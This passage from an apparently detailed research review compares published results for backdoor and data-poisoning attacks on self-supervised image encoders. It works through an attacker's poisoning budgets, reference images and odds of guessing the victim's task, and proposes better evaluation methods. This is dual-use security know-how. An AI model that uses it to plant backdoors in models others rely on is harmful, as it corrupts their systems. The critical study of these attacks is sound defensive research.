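| Other ImageNet classes | 61.1% | 77.1% | 54.7% | 84.3% |
| STL-10 | 70.2% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 52.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.2% | 42.9% | 53.5% | 49.8% |

The clean accuracies suggest that a mismatch between the reference samples and the downstream data doesn't explain why the attack's success fell by up to half. The attacker's poisoned images make up only about 0.5 percent of the pre-training data, so exchanging them should hardly affect accuracy on ordinary images. In the main experiment, five attacks with very different poisoned images all left the MoCo v2 classifier between 67.6 and 68.4 percent accurate. New reference samples could not plausibly lower that to 52 percent or raise it to 70, so the classifier was almost certainly given different images to classify.

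In each row, the reference samples and the downstream images apparently come from the same dataset. The accompanying text supports this reading, as Chen and colleagues describe a mismatch "between the pre-training and downstream" data and attribute the lower figures to features less suited to the new domain. The test therefore varies how far both sets lie from the pre-training data, while both still share a source.

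The test therefore cannot show what an attacker loses by using web photographs against a dataset like the insurer's. That would require a row whose reference samples and downstream images came from different datasets. The target class, the number of classes and the resolution also change between rows, so the decline cannot be attributed to any one of them.

The number of classes makes the decline look smaller than it is. Chance is about 10 percent with ten classes but only about 1 percent with 100. If $c$ is the chance rate, the attack's share of the possible improvement is

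$$\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-c}{1-c}$$

For MoCo v2, this lowers the result from 43 to 37 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 59 to 54 percent on STL-10, while the result for the other ImageNet classes stays at 77 percent.

Poorly suited features may explain part of the decline. STL-10 and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes, so we can compare them directly. With MoCo v2, clean accuracy and attack success were both much higher on STL-10. With SimSiam, clean accuracy was 17 points higher on STL-10, but attack success was only about two points higher.

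Resolution is another possible cause. STL-10 images are 96 pixels wide and CIFAR-10 images are 32, so they look blurred when enlarged to the size of ordinary ImageNet pictures. From poisoned images, the encoder might learn to associate the trigger with blur as well as with the target class. Every downstream image from the same dataset is equally blurred, so that association would not help the classifier choose the target class over the others. Chen and colleagues do not test this.

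An experiment on CorruptEncoder suggests that an attack need not be weaker when the downstream data differ from the pre-training data. Zhang and colleagues changed only the pre-training data and kept the same downstream task, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. The table gives their results with MoCo v2.

| Pre-training data | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Default set of 100 other ImageNet classes | 61.2% | 89.9% |
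| Another set of ImageNet classes | 52.1% | 96.9% |
| MSCOCO (everyday scenes) | 56.9% | 93.4% |
| SUN397 (photographs of places) | 48.4% | 93.2% |

Clean accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points, which indicates that the features became less suited to the downstream task, yet the attack succeeded slightly more often. The two experiments use different attacks, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they do show that less suitable features alone don't explain a weaker attack. Both take the reference samples from the same dataset as the downstream images, so neither tests the harder case where the datasets differ.

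### The re-evaluation of six attacks in 2026

Dai and colleagues compared six data poisoning attacks under the same conditions and rated how sensitive each is to the downstream task. They rated PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder as highly sensitive, SSL-Backdoor as less sensitive, and CTRL, BLTO and Noisy Alignment as independent of it. If these ratings are right, an attacker who uses CorruptEncoder would need to know much more about the insurer's data than one who uses Noisy Alignment.

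For the main comparison, Dai and colleagues pre-trained encoders on CIFAR-10 for 600 epochs using SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam. The target class was trucks, and the poisoning rate was 1 percent. The table gives the range across the four methods, with approximate figures where they reported no exact ones.

| Attack | ASR, CIFAR-10 | ASR, ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 13–39% | near chance |
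| PoisonedEncoder | about 10% | not tested |
| CTRL | 10–98% | near chance |
| BLTO | 91–93% | about 10 points lower |
| CorruptEncoder | about 10% | not tested |
| Noisy Alignment | over 88% | 85% to nearly 100% |

PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder did no better than chance with any of the four methods. Dai and colleagues attribute this to clean truck images in the pre-training data. They argue that both attacks rely on the target class being absent from that data, so that the encoder can associate the trigger with the class without interference. They therefore left both attacks out of the later experiments.

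This comparison does not vary source overlap, class overlap or the downstream task. All six attacks target the same class of the same dataset, and the reference samples presumably come from CIFAR-10 too. The ratings for sensitivity to the downstream task are therefore based on how the attacks choose their target class and on two failures in one setting. To measure sensitivity directly, Dai and colleagues would have had to compare success rates for the same poisoned encoder on several downstream tasks.

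Zhang and colleagues report results that conflict with both the rating and the explanation. They claim that one poisoned encoder can attack every downstream task that contains the target class, and they support this with a test on three tasks. They also used the same 100 ImageNet classes for pre-training and the downstream task, with the Greater Swiss Mountain Dog as the target, so the pre-training data contained ordinary images of the target class. CorruptEncoder succeeded 96.2 percent of the time in this setting, its highest rate on the four tasks in their main comparison.

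Clean images of the target class therefore do not always prevent the attack. They may still have mattered in the test by Dai and colleagues, where a tenth of the pre-training images showed trucks, while only about a hundredth showed the dog in the other experiment. The CIFAR-10 images are also much smaller, which leaves little room for both a reference object and a trigger. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which one was decisive.

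Dai and colleagues changed the downstream data in a second experiment, on watermarks. They pre-trained encoders on poisoned CIFAR-10 images and then fine-tuned them on STL-10 or on ImageNette, a small set of ImageNet classes. The poisoned and downstream images therefore had no source overlap. However, the experiment covers only four attacks, because PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder had already been excluded.

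It also measures something other than attack success. Dai and colleagues compute

$$\Delta = S' - S$$

where $S'$ is the average cosine similarity between the model's outputs for pairs of triggered images, and $S$ is the same average for clean images. The table gives $\Delta$ for SimCLR encoders, based on the probabilities that the classifier assigns to each class.

| Attack | Downstream CIFAR-10 | Downstream STL-10 | Downstream ImageNette |
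|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| CTRL | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| BLTO | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Noisy Alignment | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.42 |

Such clustering does not mean that the classifier picks the class the attacker wanted. Suppose it labels every triggered image "ship" when the attacker wanted "truck". If the classifier outputs only a label, any two triggered images get the same output, so $S'$ is 1. Two clean images from ten equally common classes get the same label about a tenth of the time, so $S$ is about 0.1. The watermark signal would then be about 0.9, close to its maximum, even though the attack success rate would be zero.

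These figures fit the ratings poorly, even as a measure of clustering. CTRL's signal fell by about two thirds on STL-10. Dai and colleagues describe it as fragile when the downstream data changes, although they had called the attack independent of the downstream task. BLTO's signal grew on both new datasets.

They could have learned much more from the same encoders by counting how many triggered images the STL-10 classifier labelled as trucks, since STL-10 has a truck class. That would have shown whether a trigger tied to trucks from one dataset still makes a classifier trained on another dataset predict "truck".

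### Testing the source by itself

None of these experiments changes only the source of the reference samples. Jia and colleagues used web images but did not compare them with images from the downstream dataset. Chen and colleagues apparently changed the reference samples and the downstream data together. Zhang and colleagues varied the pre-training data, and Dai and colleagues varied the downstream data without measuring attack success. None of the four papers reports testing reference samples from an image generator, which an attacker could use to produce a Rottweiler in whatever setting the attacker guesses the insurer uses.

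To test this directly, researchers would keep the attack, pre-training data, downstream task and target class the same, and draw reference images at random from the downstream test split, a web search and an image generator. They would report every draw, including images that the classifier misclassifies. They should also vary the number of reference photographs. If web photographs fail only because some are unusual, the attack's success rate should rise towards the rate for test-split images as the attacker adds more. If web photographs in general differ from the downstream data, the success rate should level off below that rate or fall.

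## Which datasets must contain the target class

An attacker can choose where the reference samples come from, but cannot choose the classes in the insurer's classifier and has little control over what else the laboratory scrapes. A targeted attack can work only if the downstream task includes the target class. The clean pre-training data need not contain that class, because the attacker's poisoned images can supply it.

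### One encoder, several downstream tasks

Many papers assume class overlap. In Jia and colleagues' attack, the attacker first picks the downstream tasks, then assigns a separate trigger and reference samples to each pair of task and target class. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024), a later model-tampering paper, does the same. Such an attacker already knows that the insurer sorts dog breeds and that Rottweiler is one of them.

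Zhang and colleagues argue that the attacker needs to know much less. They say the attacker can pick any class, find a few reference samples and poison the pre-training data, and that every later task containing the class is then vulnerable. They tested one poisoned encoder on three tasks sampled at random from ImageNet, all of which contained the target class, the African hunting dog.

| Task | Clean accuracy, clean encoder | Clean accuracy, poisoned encoder | ASR |
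|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | 61.2% | 89.9% |
| 2 | 63.0% | 63.3% | 92.7% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 64.2% | 90.4% |

These figures come from the table in the paper. The paper's text gives 91.6 and 90.1 percent for the second and third tasks, which does not change the conclusion.

All three tasks take their hunting dogs from ImageNet, so they differ mainly in their rival classes. That difference could have mattered, since a task with many similar animals leaves less room for error. Roughly 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so a random 100-class task would contain about a dozen. The attack apparently worked with different sets of rival classes. The test doesn't cover a task that takes its hunting dogs from another source or gives them a different label.

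### Evaluators who add the class themselves

*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* used BadEncoder to backdoor CLIP's image encoder, with trucks as the target class. It then tested the encoder on Food101, a dataset of 101 kinds of dishes, and VOC2007, a dataset of everyday objects. Neither has a truck class, so the paper added truck pictures from STL-10 to the training sets.

| Downstream data | Truck class | ASR, linear classifier | ASR, matching images to sentences |
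|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | Already there | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Food101 | Added | 97.9% | almost 100% |
| VOC2007 | Added | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The results support the claim that the encoder places triggered images near trucks whatever the other classes are. This is narrower than the paper's conclusion that the attack remains effective without being aimed at a specific downstream dataset, because a classifier for restaurant dishes, for example, would not normally include trucks.

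The same paper tested CTRL, the data poisoning attack with a frequency pattern, on two encoders. The target class was airplanes for one and tench, a fish, for the other. Where the downstream data lacked the target class, the researchers added images of it from the pre-training data.

| Pre-training data | Target class | Downstream data | Target class there | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Airplane | STL-10 | Already there | 25.6% |
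| CIFAR-10 | Airplane | GTSRB (traffic signs) | Added | 41.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Airplane | SVHN (house numbers) | Added | 62.6% |
| ImageNet-100 | Tench | GTSRB | Added | 68.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | Tench | SVHN | Added | 90.8% |

The paper also reports 17.3 percent for the tench on STL-10 and lists that dataset as needing nothing added. STL-10 has no fish class, so it is unclear what this figure measures.

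Class overlap was evidently not enough for CTRL to succeed reliably. Its airplane attack succeeded 93.8 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 but 25.6 percent on STL-10, which also contains airplanes. Some of that gap may come from the classifiers, because the CIFAR-10 test used a nearest-neighbour classifier in feature space and the STL-10 test used a linear classifier.

More surprisingly, the attack did better where the class had been missing. One likely reason is that the added airplanes came from the same collection as the poisoned images, while STL-10's own airplanes did not. Another is that airplane is the only class in the extended SVHN that isn't a digit. If the trigger makes a house number look unusual, the classifier may label it "airplane" because no digit fits. Running triggered images through a clean encoder would separate this effect from the backdoor, but the paper gives no such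 baseline for these tests. Adding a class by hand may therefore overstate how well an attack works, even on the artificial task.

### When the class is missing or has a broader label

If the insurer's classifier has no Rottweiler class, what happens to a triggered image mostly has to be inferred. The attacker influences the image's features but not the classifier's list of classes. If the attack has worked, those features are close to those of the reference samples, so the triggered image should get whatever label the classifier gives to a photograph of a Rottweiler. A terrier classifier would probably choose a black and tan breed, such as the Manchester terrier. VOC2007 has classes for cars and buses, so without the added trucks a triggered image might well have been labeled a bus. Food101's classes are all dishes, so it is hard to predict which label an image with truck-like features would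 get.

The attack then becomes untargeted, although its errors may still be consistent. Xue and Lou saw something similar when BadEncoder missed its target and the classifier put triggered images into a different class of cat. Wang and colleagues' transfer test also suggests this. Accuracy on triggered CIFAR-10 images fell by more than 20 points when the ImageNet-100 encoders had backdoors. That might satisfy an attacker who wanted only to cause errors, but it would not satisfy one who wanted a particular insurance premium.

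Now suppose the insurer sorts animals into "dog", "cat" and "horse". A Rottweiler is a dog, so triggered images should be classified as "dog" if the classifier recognises the reference samples as dogs. This ought to be easier than targeting a single breed. In the earlier invented example, the reference sample lay slightly on the Dobermann side of the boundary, and only a third of triggered images were classified as Rottweiler. A label that covered both breeds would include all of them. Zhang and colleagues regard features shared by several classes as a weakness in a reference object, but those features help when the target label is "dog".

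A broad label also makes the attack less useful. The attacker can no longer choose the breed, and a triggered picture of a poodle would get its correct label. With only three classes, a classifier might choose "dog" for many triggered images by chance, so a high success rate would be weaker evidence that the attack worked.

The reverse mismatch is probably worse for the attacker. An attacker who targets "dog" might collect photographs of a poodle, a beagle and a husky. If the insurer's classifier sorts breeds, triggered images could be embedded near any of the three or near a fourth breed between them. Zhang and colleagues give "dog" and "arbitrary animal classification" as an example of a class and a task that contains it, but their experiment used one specific class, defined the same way in every task.

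### Whether the clean pre-training data needs the class

Some attacks require the pre-training data to already contain the target class. Saha and colleagues, for example, paste the trigger onto images of that class in the dataset. An attacker who tampers with the encoder can instead use a reference image that the encoder never saw in pre-training. BadEncoder worked on traffic signs and house numbers after pre-training on CIFAR-10, which contains neither.

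CorruptEncoder is the best test of whether data poisoning works when the clean pre-training data lacks the target class. By default, Zhang and colleagues pre-train on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and attack a task with 100 other classes. Across four target classes from the second group, success rates ranged from 84.3 percent for ski mask to 99.4 percent for Komondor. The success rate also exceeded 93 percent after pre-training on MSCOCO's everyday scenes or SUN397's photographs of places. Those figures were for MoCo v2. With MSF, another self-supervised method, the success rate was 93.5 percent on MSCOCO and 99.8 percent on SUN397.

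They also ran four attacks on a task with the same 100 classes as the pre-training data, which allows a rough comparison.

| Attack | ASR, target class in the clean pre-training data | ASR, target class not among its labels |
|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 5.5% | 14.3% |
| CTRL | 28.8% | 20.5% |
| PoisonedEncoder | 76.7% | 53.2% |
| CorruptEncoder | 96.2% | 89.9% |

Three of the four attacks did better when the class was present. However, the two columns used different targets, the Greater Swiss Mountain Dog and the African hunting dog, and the choice of target can easily produce differences this large. PoisonedEncoder's success rate ranged from 7.3 to 61.0 percent across the four targets in the second task. The comparison therefore doesn't show that clean images of the target class help, but it counts against any general rule that attacks need these images or fail when they are present.

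In the shift test that Chen and colleagues ran, Noisy Alignment also worked on ImageNet classes outside its pre-training set, though less well.

### How poisoned images supply a scarce class

CorruptEncoder's 650 poisoned images all contain an object from the target class, in this case a hunting dog. A typical ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images, so the attacker adds about half that many images of hunting dogs to a dataset that may have had none. The 650 images show only three different dogs, but that is enough for the encoder to associate the trigger with those three.

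The attack also needs the encoder to give the three animals features similar to those of other hunting dogs, since the insurer's classifier learns the class from other photographs. The encoder can't learn much from three animals about how the class varies, so its ability to give hunting dogs similar features probably comes mostly from the rest of the pre-training data. An encoder trained on many mammals has learned features for fur, ears and legs, and a new species will have its own combination of them.

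The clean encoder's accuracy supports this explanation, because it suggests that an encoder can group pictures of a class fairly well without having trained on it. A linear classifier on the encoder's features was 60.8 percent accurate on the second task, although the encoder had trained on none of that task's 100 classes. Accuracy on the 100 classes from pre-training was 69.3 percent. The classifier for those classes had only a tenth of the usual labelled images, so the true advantage of having seen a class may be larger than 8.5 points.

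This would also explain why the same approach is harder when the attacker has only a caption, as with the rare classes in the image-text experiments. An encoder can learn what a lorikeet's feathers look like from pictures of other animals, but not the word "lorikeet".

CorruptEncoder+ adds support images, which contain more examples of the target class. With the African hunting dog as the target, these images raised the success rate from 89.9 to 97.8 percent.

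### Scarce or absent?

Whether the target class was absent from the clean data depends on the dataset. The two sets of ImageNet classes are separate, and Zhang and colleagues state that they avoided any overlap with the downstream classes when they varied the size of the pre-training set. But an ImageNet label names only one object in a picture, so objects from a supposedly absent class can still appear beside the labelled one. The default pre-training set also included the Greater Swiss Mountain Dog, so the encoder had seen dogs.

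The attack on flower species is a more demanding case because ImageNet has hardly any flower classes, so the encoder can have had little training in telling flowers apart. With the lotus as the target, CorruptEncoder still succeeded 89.0 percent of the time, compared with zero for a clean encoder.

Zhang and colleagues report no such check for MSCOCO or SUN397. MSCOCO has many pictures of dogs, and SUN397's photographs of places can include animals. African hunting dogs are probably scarce in both datasets, but confirming that they are absent would require searching the images. A stricter experiment would remove every picture of the target class from the clean data, then put them back in stages and measure the attack's success each time.

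The opposite case matters more for a laboratory that scrapes a billion images, because its data will contain many clean images of Rottweilers, perhaps far more than the attacker can add. In the test where CorruptEncoder reached 96.2 percent, the data had only about two clean images of the target class for every poisoned one. Dai and colleagues suspect that clean images interfere with the attack, and a ratio of 100 to one would be a much better test of that.

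### Guessing the downstream task

An attacker who doesn't know the downstream task can hedge by planting several backdoors, each with its own trigger and target class. Zhang and colleagues report successful attacks on three target classes at once and, in a separate experiment, on three downstream tasks at once. Chen and colleagues tested Noisy Alignment on larger sets of targets, using SimSiam encoders.

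| Targets at once | ASR, first set of classes | ASR, second set of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 97.4% (ski mask and Shih-Tzu) | 98.3% (mixing bowl and carbonara) |
| Three | 96.7% (coyote, honeycomb and little blue heron) | 96.5% (ski mask, tripod and Chesapeake Bay retriever) |
| Four | 94.3% (Chihuahua, bookcase, pickup truck and vacuum) | 92.7% (borzoi, throne, pickup truck and pedestal) |

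Clean accuracy stayed between 65.6 and 66.4 percent. Success fell slightly as the number of targets grew, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the encoder's limited capacity. They kept the number of poisoned images per target at half the size of a class, so four targets would take about 2,600 poisoned images, or 2 percent of the pre-training data. The attacker also needs reference samples for each of the four targets.

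All these targets were classes in the downstream task. The experiment shows that several backdoors can coexist in one encoder, but not how often a guess would be right. Suppose the insurer's task consists of $K$ classes drawn at random from 1,000, and the attacker has planted backdoors for $m$ of the 1,000. The chance that the task contains at least one of them is

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{1000-m}{K}}{\binom{1000}{K}}$$

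The fraction is the share of possible tasks that avoid all the attacker's targets.

| Classes in the downstream task | One target | Four targets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 34.4% |

Seven targets would give the attacker slightly better than even odds against a 100-class task, but a 10-class task would require 67. At 650 poisoned images per target, 67 targets would take about 43,500 images, a third of the size of ImageNet-100.

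An attacker can guess much better than this because real tasks are not random draws. If they expect a dog-breed classifier that covers 25 of 120 breeds, a randomly chosen breed has a 21 percent chance of being included, and choosing four breeds raises the chance that at least one is included to 61 percent. Choosing popular breeds would improve the odds. An attacker interested in traffic signs could target the stop sign and be almost sure that it would be among the classes. The calculation also ignores broader labels, so a Rottweiler backdoor that produced "dog" in a general animal classifier would count as a miss.

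Planting four backdoors helps only if the attacker can find out which one works. An attacker who can query the insurer's classifier can try each trigger in turn, but one with a single attempt must pick one trigger, and the chance that its class is in a random 10-class task is still 1 percent.

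## Why published success rates disagree

The same attack can succeed 5 percent of the time in one paper and 51 percent in another, so a list of attacks with their reference samples and success rates would not reliably show how many photographs an attacker needs. Zhang et al. and Chen et al. both tested SSL-Backdoor, CTRL and a version of CorruptEncoder on MoCo v2 encoders. Both used 100 ImageNet classes for pre-training and the downstream task, and about 650 poisoned images.

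| Attack | Target-class images | ASR, Zhang and colleagues | ASR, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | about 650 | 5.5% | 50.9% |
| CTRL | about 650 | 28.8% | 1.1% |
| CorruptEncoder | 3 | 96.2% | 55.1% (CorruptEncoder+, which adds support images) |

The first set of results suggests that three photographs work far better than 650, and that CTRL is five times as effective as SSL-Backdoor. In the second set, a handful of photographs works about as well as 650, and CTRL hardly works.

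Attacks often do worse when a rival group runs them. Sun and colleagues reported a 98.6 percent success rate for BLTO on ImageNet-100 with SimSiam, while Chen and colleagues measured 31.6 percent with half as many poisoned images. Chen and colleagues treat BadEncoder as an upper bound because the attacker controls the training, but it succeeded only 65 to 82 percent of the time in their CIFAR-10 tests, and their own data poisoning attack beat it with three of the four training methods. Jia and colleagues had reported at least 95 percent for BadEncoder in all their main tests, so the upper bound was probably too low.

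### What differed between the two experiments

| | Zhang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target class | Greater Swiss Mountain Dog | Not stated |
| References for CorruptEncoder | Three random test images | The reference images that the attack's developers published |
| Trigger patch | Smaller | 56 percent larger in area |
| Pre-training | 200 epochs (passes over the data) | 300 epochs |
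| Images per batch | 256 | 512 |
| Labelled data for the classifier | A tenth of each class | No limit mentioned |
| Scaling features to equal length | Not mentioned | Yes |
| When they measured success | Not stated | At the end of training |

No one has changed these settings one at a time, so any explanation is partly guesswork. A single cause would have to make SSL-Backdoor nine times as successful while weakening the other two attacks. A larger patch, for example, might help SSL-Backdoor, but it should also help CorruptEncoder, and it is irrelevant to CTRL, which doesn't use a patch.

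For SSL-Backdoor, the higher figure, 50.9 percent, is the unusual one. Saha and colleagues, who developed the attack, tried five target classes in the early version of their paper, with about 650 poisoned images each. The success rates calculated from their counts range from 1.6 percent for ambulances to 25.6 percent for Rottweilers. The 5.5 percent figure falls within that range, but 50.9 percent is about twice the highest rate. Chen and colleagues used the same 100 classes and patch size as Saha and colleagues, so neither can explain the difference. However, Chen and colleagues used longer training, larger batches and scaled features, and may have had an easier target class.

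Scaling the features could matter because a linear classifier adds a fixed offset to each class's score. Suppose the target class's lead over its nearest rival equals the length of the feature vector minus 0.4. If a triggered image has a vector of length 0.3, the target class loses by 0.1. If the classifier first scales every vector to length 1, without changing its direction, the target class wins by 0.6. With other offsets, scaling could hurt the attack instead. Neither group reports results both with and without scaling.

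The amount of labelled data also affects the success rate. Saha and colleagues trained two sets of classifiers on the same poisoned encoders, one with all the ImageNet-100 labels and the other with 1 percent of them. The average success rate was 48 percent for the first set and 21 percent for the second. For laptops, it fell from 81 to 25 percent. Limiting the labels to a tenth may therefore have lowered the 5.5 percent figure.

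Blurring is a likelier explanation for CTRL's low result. Sun and colleagues found that adding blur to the victim's pre-training distortions cut CTRL's success on ImageNet-100 from 35.6 to 1.0 percent. Chen and colleagues included blurring, and removing it raised CTRL's success on CIFAR-10 from 11.2 to 40.1 percent with MoCo v2 and from 22.0 to 81.1 percent with SimCLR. But Zhang and colleagues apparently blurred images too, since they followed the original MoCo v2 procedure and mention blurring among its distortions, and CTRL still succeeded 28.8 percent of the time. They may have used a stronger trigger that survived the blur.

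Sun and colleagues found that CTRL succeeded 24 to 35 percent of the time on CIFAR-10, whereas Li and colleagues, who developed it, reported 62 to 85 percent. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to better pre-training, which made their classifiers about 90 percent accurate instead of 80 percent. This explanation can't apply generally, because on ImageNet-100 they measured a higher success rate than Li and colleagues did, 36 to 47 percent compared with 20 to 39 percent. Li and colleagues had shrunk the ImageNet-100 images to 64 by 64 pixels, which may have made the attack harder.

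The published reference images may be why CorruptEncoder's figure is lower. An attack with so few references depends on how well the classifier recognises them, and Chen and colleagues don't report checking this. The larger trigger is unlikely to be the cause, because Zhang and colleagues found that success stayed high once the trigger exceeded a fairly small size.

### Success can fall late in training

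Chen and colleagues tracked CorruptEncoder's success rate during pre-training. It reached 60 to 80 percent within the first 50 to 100 epochs with both MoCo v2 and BYOL, then often declined. They saw a similar decline with CTRL. In their main results, measured at the end of training, CorruptEncoder+ succeeded 55.1 percent of the time with MoCo v2 and 20.4 percent with BYOL.

They conjecture that contrastive learning first links the trigger to the reference images, then weakens the link as it spreads the features of different images apart. This explanation does not fit BYOL easily, because BYOL's loss does not compare different images, yet CorruptEncoder+ ended lower with BYOL than with MoCo v2. Sun and colleagues argue that any contrastive method must spread features somehow, or the encoder could give every image the same features. If so, the conjecture could still hold for BYOL, but neither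 group has tested whether reducing the spreading prevents the decline.

The decline can explain only part of the gap between 96.2 and 55.1 percent. Even at its peak, the attack reached no more than about 80 percent in the runs that Chen and colleagues tracked. Nor can we treat epoch 200 of their 300-epoch run as equivalent to the end of a 200-epoch run. They lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, along a cosine curve:

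$$\eta(t) = \frac{\eta_0}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

where $\eta_0$ is the starting rate, $t$ is the current epoch and $T$ is the total number of epochs. At epoch 200 of 300, the rate is still a quarter of its starting value, whereas a 200-epoch run on the same schedule would end with a rate near zero. To measure the effect of training length, researchers would need to complete separate runs of different lengths.

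The attacker can't choose when the victim stops training, so the success rate at the end of training is a better measure of the threat than the peak. Dai and colleagues attributed CorruptEncoder's failure in their re-evaluation to clean images of the target class, but they trained for 600 epochs, so training length might also have contributed.

### How much of the success comes from the poisoning

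To find out what poisoning contributes, researchers have to add the same trigger to the same test images and classify them with a clean encoder. This baseline success rate is usually tiny when the trigger is an arbitrary coloured patch. Saha and colleagues counted an average of 14 false positives among 4,950 images, or 0.3 percent, and Zhang and colleagues measured between 0 and 1.5 percent on their four tasks.

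BLTO's baseline can be much higher because its optimised trigger can contain features of the target class, such as the tentacles in the nautilus trigger. The victim's encoder could respond to those features even if it had never been trained on a poisoned image.

Chen and colleagues report that BLTO's triggers succeed 80 to 90 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 even without poisoning. They therefore also give "normalised" rates, apparently by subtracting a clean encoder's success rate. The clean-encoder column below is calculated on that assumption.

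| Training method | ASR, poisoned encoder | ASR, clean encoder | Normalised ASR | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 99.1% | 86.0% | 13.1% | 94% |
| BYOL | 99.4% | 90.3% | 9.1% | 94% |
| SimSiam | 99.1% | 81.4% | 17.7% | 95% |
| SimCLR | 98.7% | 83.1% | 15.6% | 92% |

The normalised rates show that poisoning added only 9 to 18 percentage points, but when a trigger already works 86 percent of the time, poisoning can add at most 14. The last column divides the gain by the largest gain possible, as in the earlier correction for chance. By this measure, poisoning worked on more than nine in ten of the images on which the trigger alone had failed. The normalised rates are therefore a poor basis for ranking BLTO below other attacks, especially since Chen and colleagues normalise only BLTO's results.

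On ImageNet-100, the same subtraction implies success rates of 9 to 31 percent on clean encoders. Poisoning added 23 to 47 points, so BLTO depended on poisoning much more there.

Sun and colleagues report much lower baselines for CIFAR-10, between 10.0 and 10.4 percent. The two groups may have trained different triggers, or Sun and colleagues may have tested clean encoders without BLTO's trigger. To settle this, someone would have to run one published trigger on several clean encoders.

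A trigger that works without poisoning helps an attacker, who doesn't have to get anything into the pre-training data. A laboratory couldn't stop such an attack by filtering that data. But the high baseline changes what the experiment shows about reference samples. BLTO's 500 truck images help create a pattern that resembles trucks to an encoder, and much of BLTO's success on CIFAR-10 seems to come from that pattern alone.

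### Results vary with the target class

Zhang and colleagues tested four target classes on their default downstream task.

| Target class | CorruptEncoder | PoisonedEncoder | CTRL | SSL-Backdoor | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komondor | 99.4% | 61.0% | 19.3% | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| Rottweiler | 90.6% | 7.3% | 37.8% | 8.0% | 0.3% |
| African hunting dog | 89.9% | 53.2% | 20.5% | 14.3% | 0.4% |
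| Ski mask | 84.3% | 37.6% | 27.9% | 14.0% | 0.4% |

CorruptEncoder has the highest success rate for every class, but the order of the other attacks varies. PoisonedEncoder is second for three of the classes and last for Rottweilers. Testing only Rottweilers would suggest that 650 images with CTRL work five times as well as three images with PoisonedEncoder, while testing only Komondors would suggest the opposite.

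These differences may come from the reference images as well as the classes. PoisonedEncoder used three for each class, and Zhang and colleagues believe the encoder partly learns to associate the trigger with the images' backgrounds, which the attack repeats. Three photographs of Rottweilers on plain lawns might give a very different result from three on cluttered sofas. Each figure is an average of three trials, but the paper doesn't report how much the trials varied or whether each used new reference images.

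CorruptEncoder's rates span only 15 points across four target classes, so an unlucky target class alone probably doesn't explain its fall from 96.2 to 55.1 percent. But four classes are a small sample, and three of them are dogs.

### Counts, ranks and rates

Some disagreements come from how researchers measure success. Saha and colleagues count false positives instead of giving a success rate. They also compute a score by dividing the target class's count by the highest count for any class. A score of 1.00 means that the target class has the most false positives, but the attack may still fail on most images. When they put the trigger on all 1,300 ambulance images, the score was 1.00 with MoCo v2, but only 409 of 4,950 images (8.3 percent) were false positives.

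Zhang and colleagues give less than 10 percent as an example of the success rate these counts convert to. The 9 percent given earlier for MoCo v2 is in that range, but the 20 percent for BYOL and the early version's average of 12 percent with 650 poisoned images are above it.

Success rates also depend on whether the test includes triggered images of the target class. This matters little on a 100-class task, but on CIFAR-10, with truck as the target class, a tenth of the test images are trucks. A 90-percent-accurate classifier on a clean encoder will label most of those correctly and mistake only about 1 percent of the other images for trucks. Counting the trucks as successes therefore gives a baseline of about 10 percent rather than 1 percent, even though the trigger has no effect.

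Papers also use the abbreviation BA for different measurements. Zhang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues use it for a backdoored classifier's accuracy on clean images. Chen and colleagues apparently use it for accuracy on triggered images, which a successful attack lowers. Under the usual definition, their BA of 12.2 percent for Noisy Alignment with MoCo v2 would mean that the classifier got most clean images wrong, but its accuracy on clean images was 68.3 percent.

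### A fair test of reference data

A fair comparison would give every attack the same reference images. Zhang and colleagues gave PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder the same ones, but gave SSL-Backdoor and CTRL 650 images each. Some of those 650 were copies, because the pet and flower datasets didn't always have enough pictures of the target class. CTRL still had its second-highest success rate, 35.4 percent, on the pet dataset. A better test would run each attack with 3, 30 and 300 different photographs while keeping the number of poisoned images at 650, to separate the effect of more photographs from that of more poisoned images.

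They would also need to repeat each test with several random draws of photographs from the same class and report every result. An average success rate of 50% could mean that the attack works half the time with every draw, or that it works every time with half the draws and never with the others. The difference matters to an attacker who has only one set of photographs.

The number of target classes should depend on how much results vary. If success rates have a standard deviation of $s$ across classes, the average over $n$ randomly chosen classes has a standard error of

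$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In the table of four target classes, $s$ is about 24 points for PoisonedEncoder and 6 for CorruptEncoder. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 23 classes for PoisonedEncoder but only two for CorruptEncoder. These estimates are rough because they come from only four classes, but they suggest that one target class is far too few to rank the less stable attacks.

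Each test also needs a clean encoder, trained with the same settings and tested with the same trigger on the same images. Researchers should report the attack's success rate on both encoders instead of only the difference, because a 13-point gain from 86 percent means something different from a 13-point gain from zero. For an attack like BLTO, they should also make a new trigger from each draw of photographs, since the photographs can affect the result through the trigger as well as through the poisoned data.
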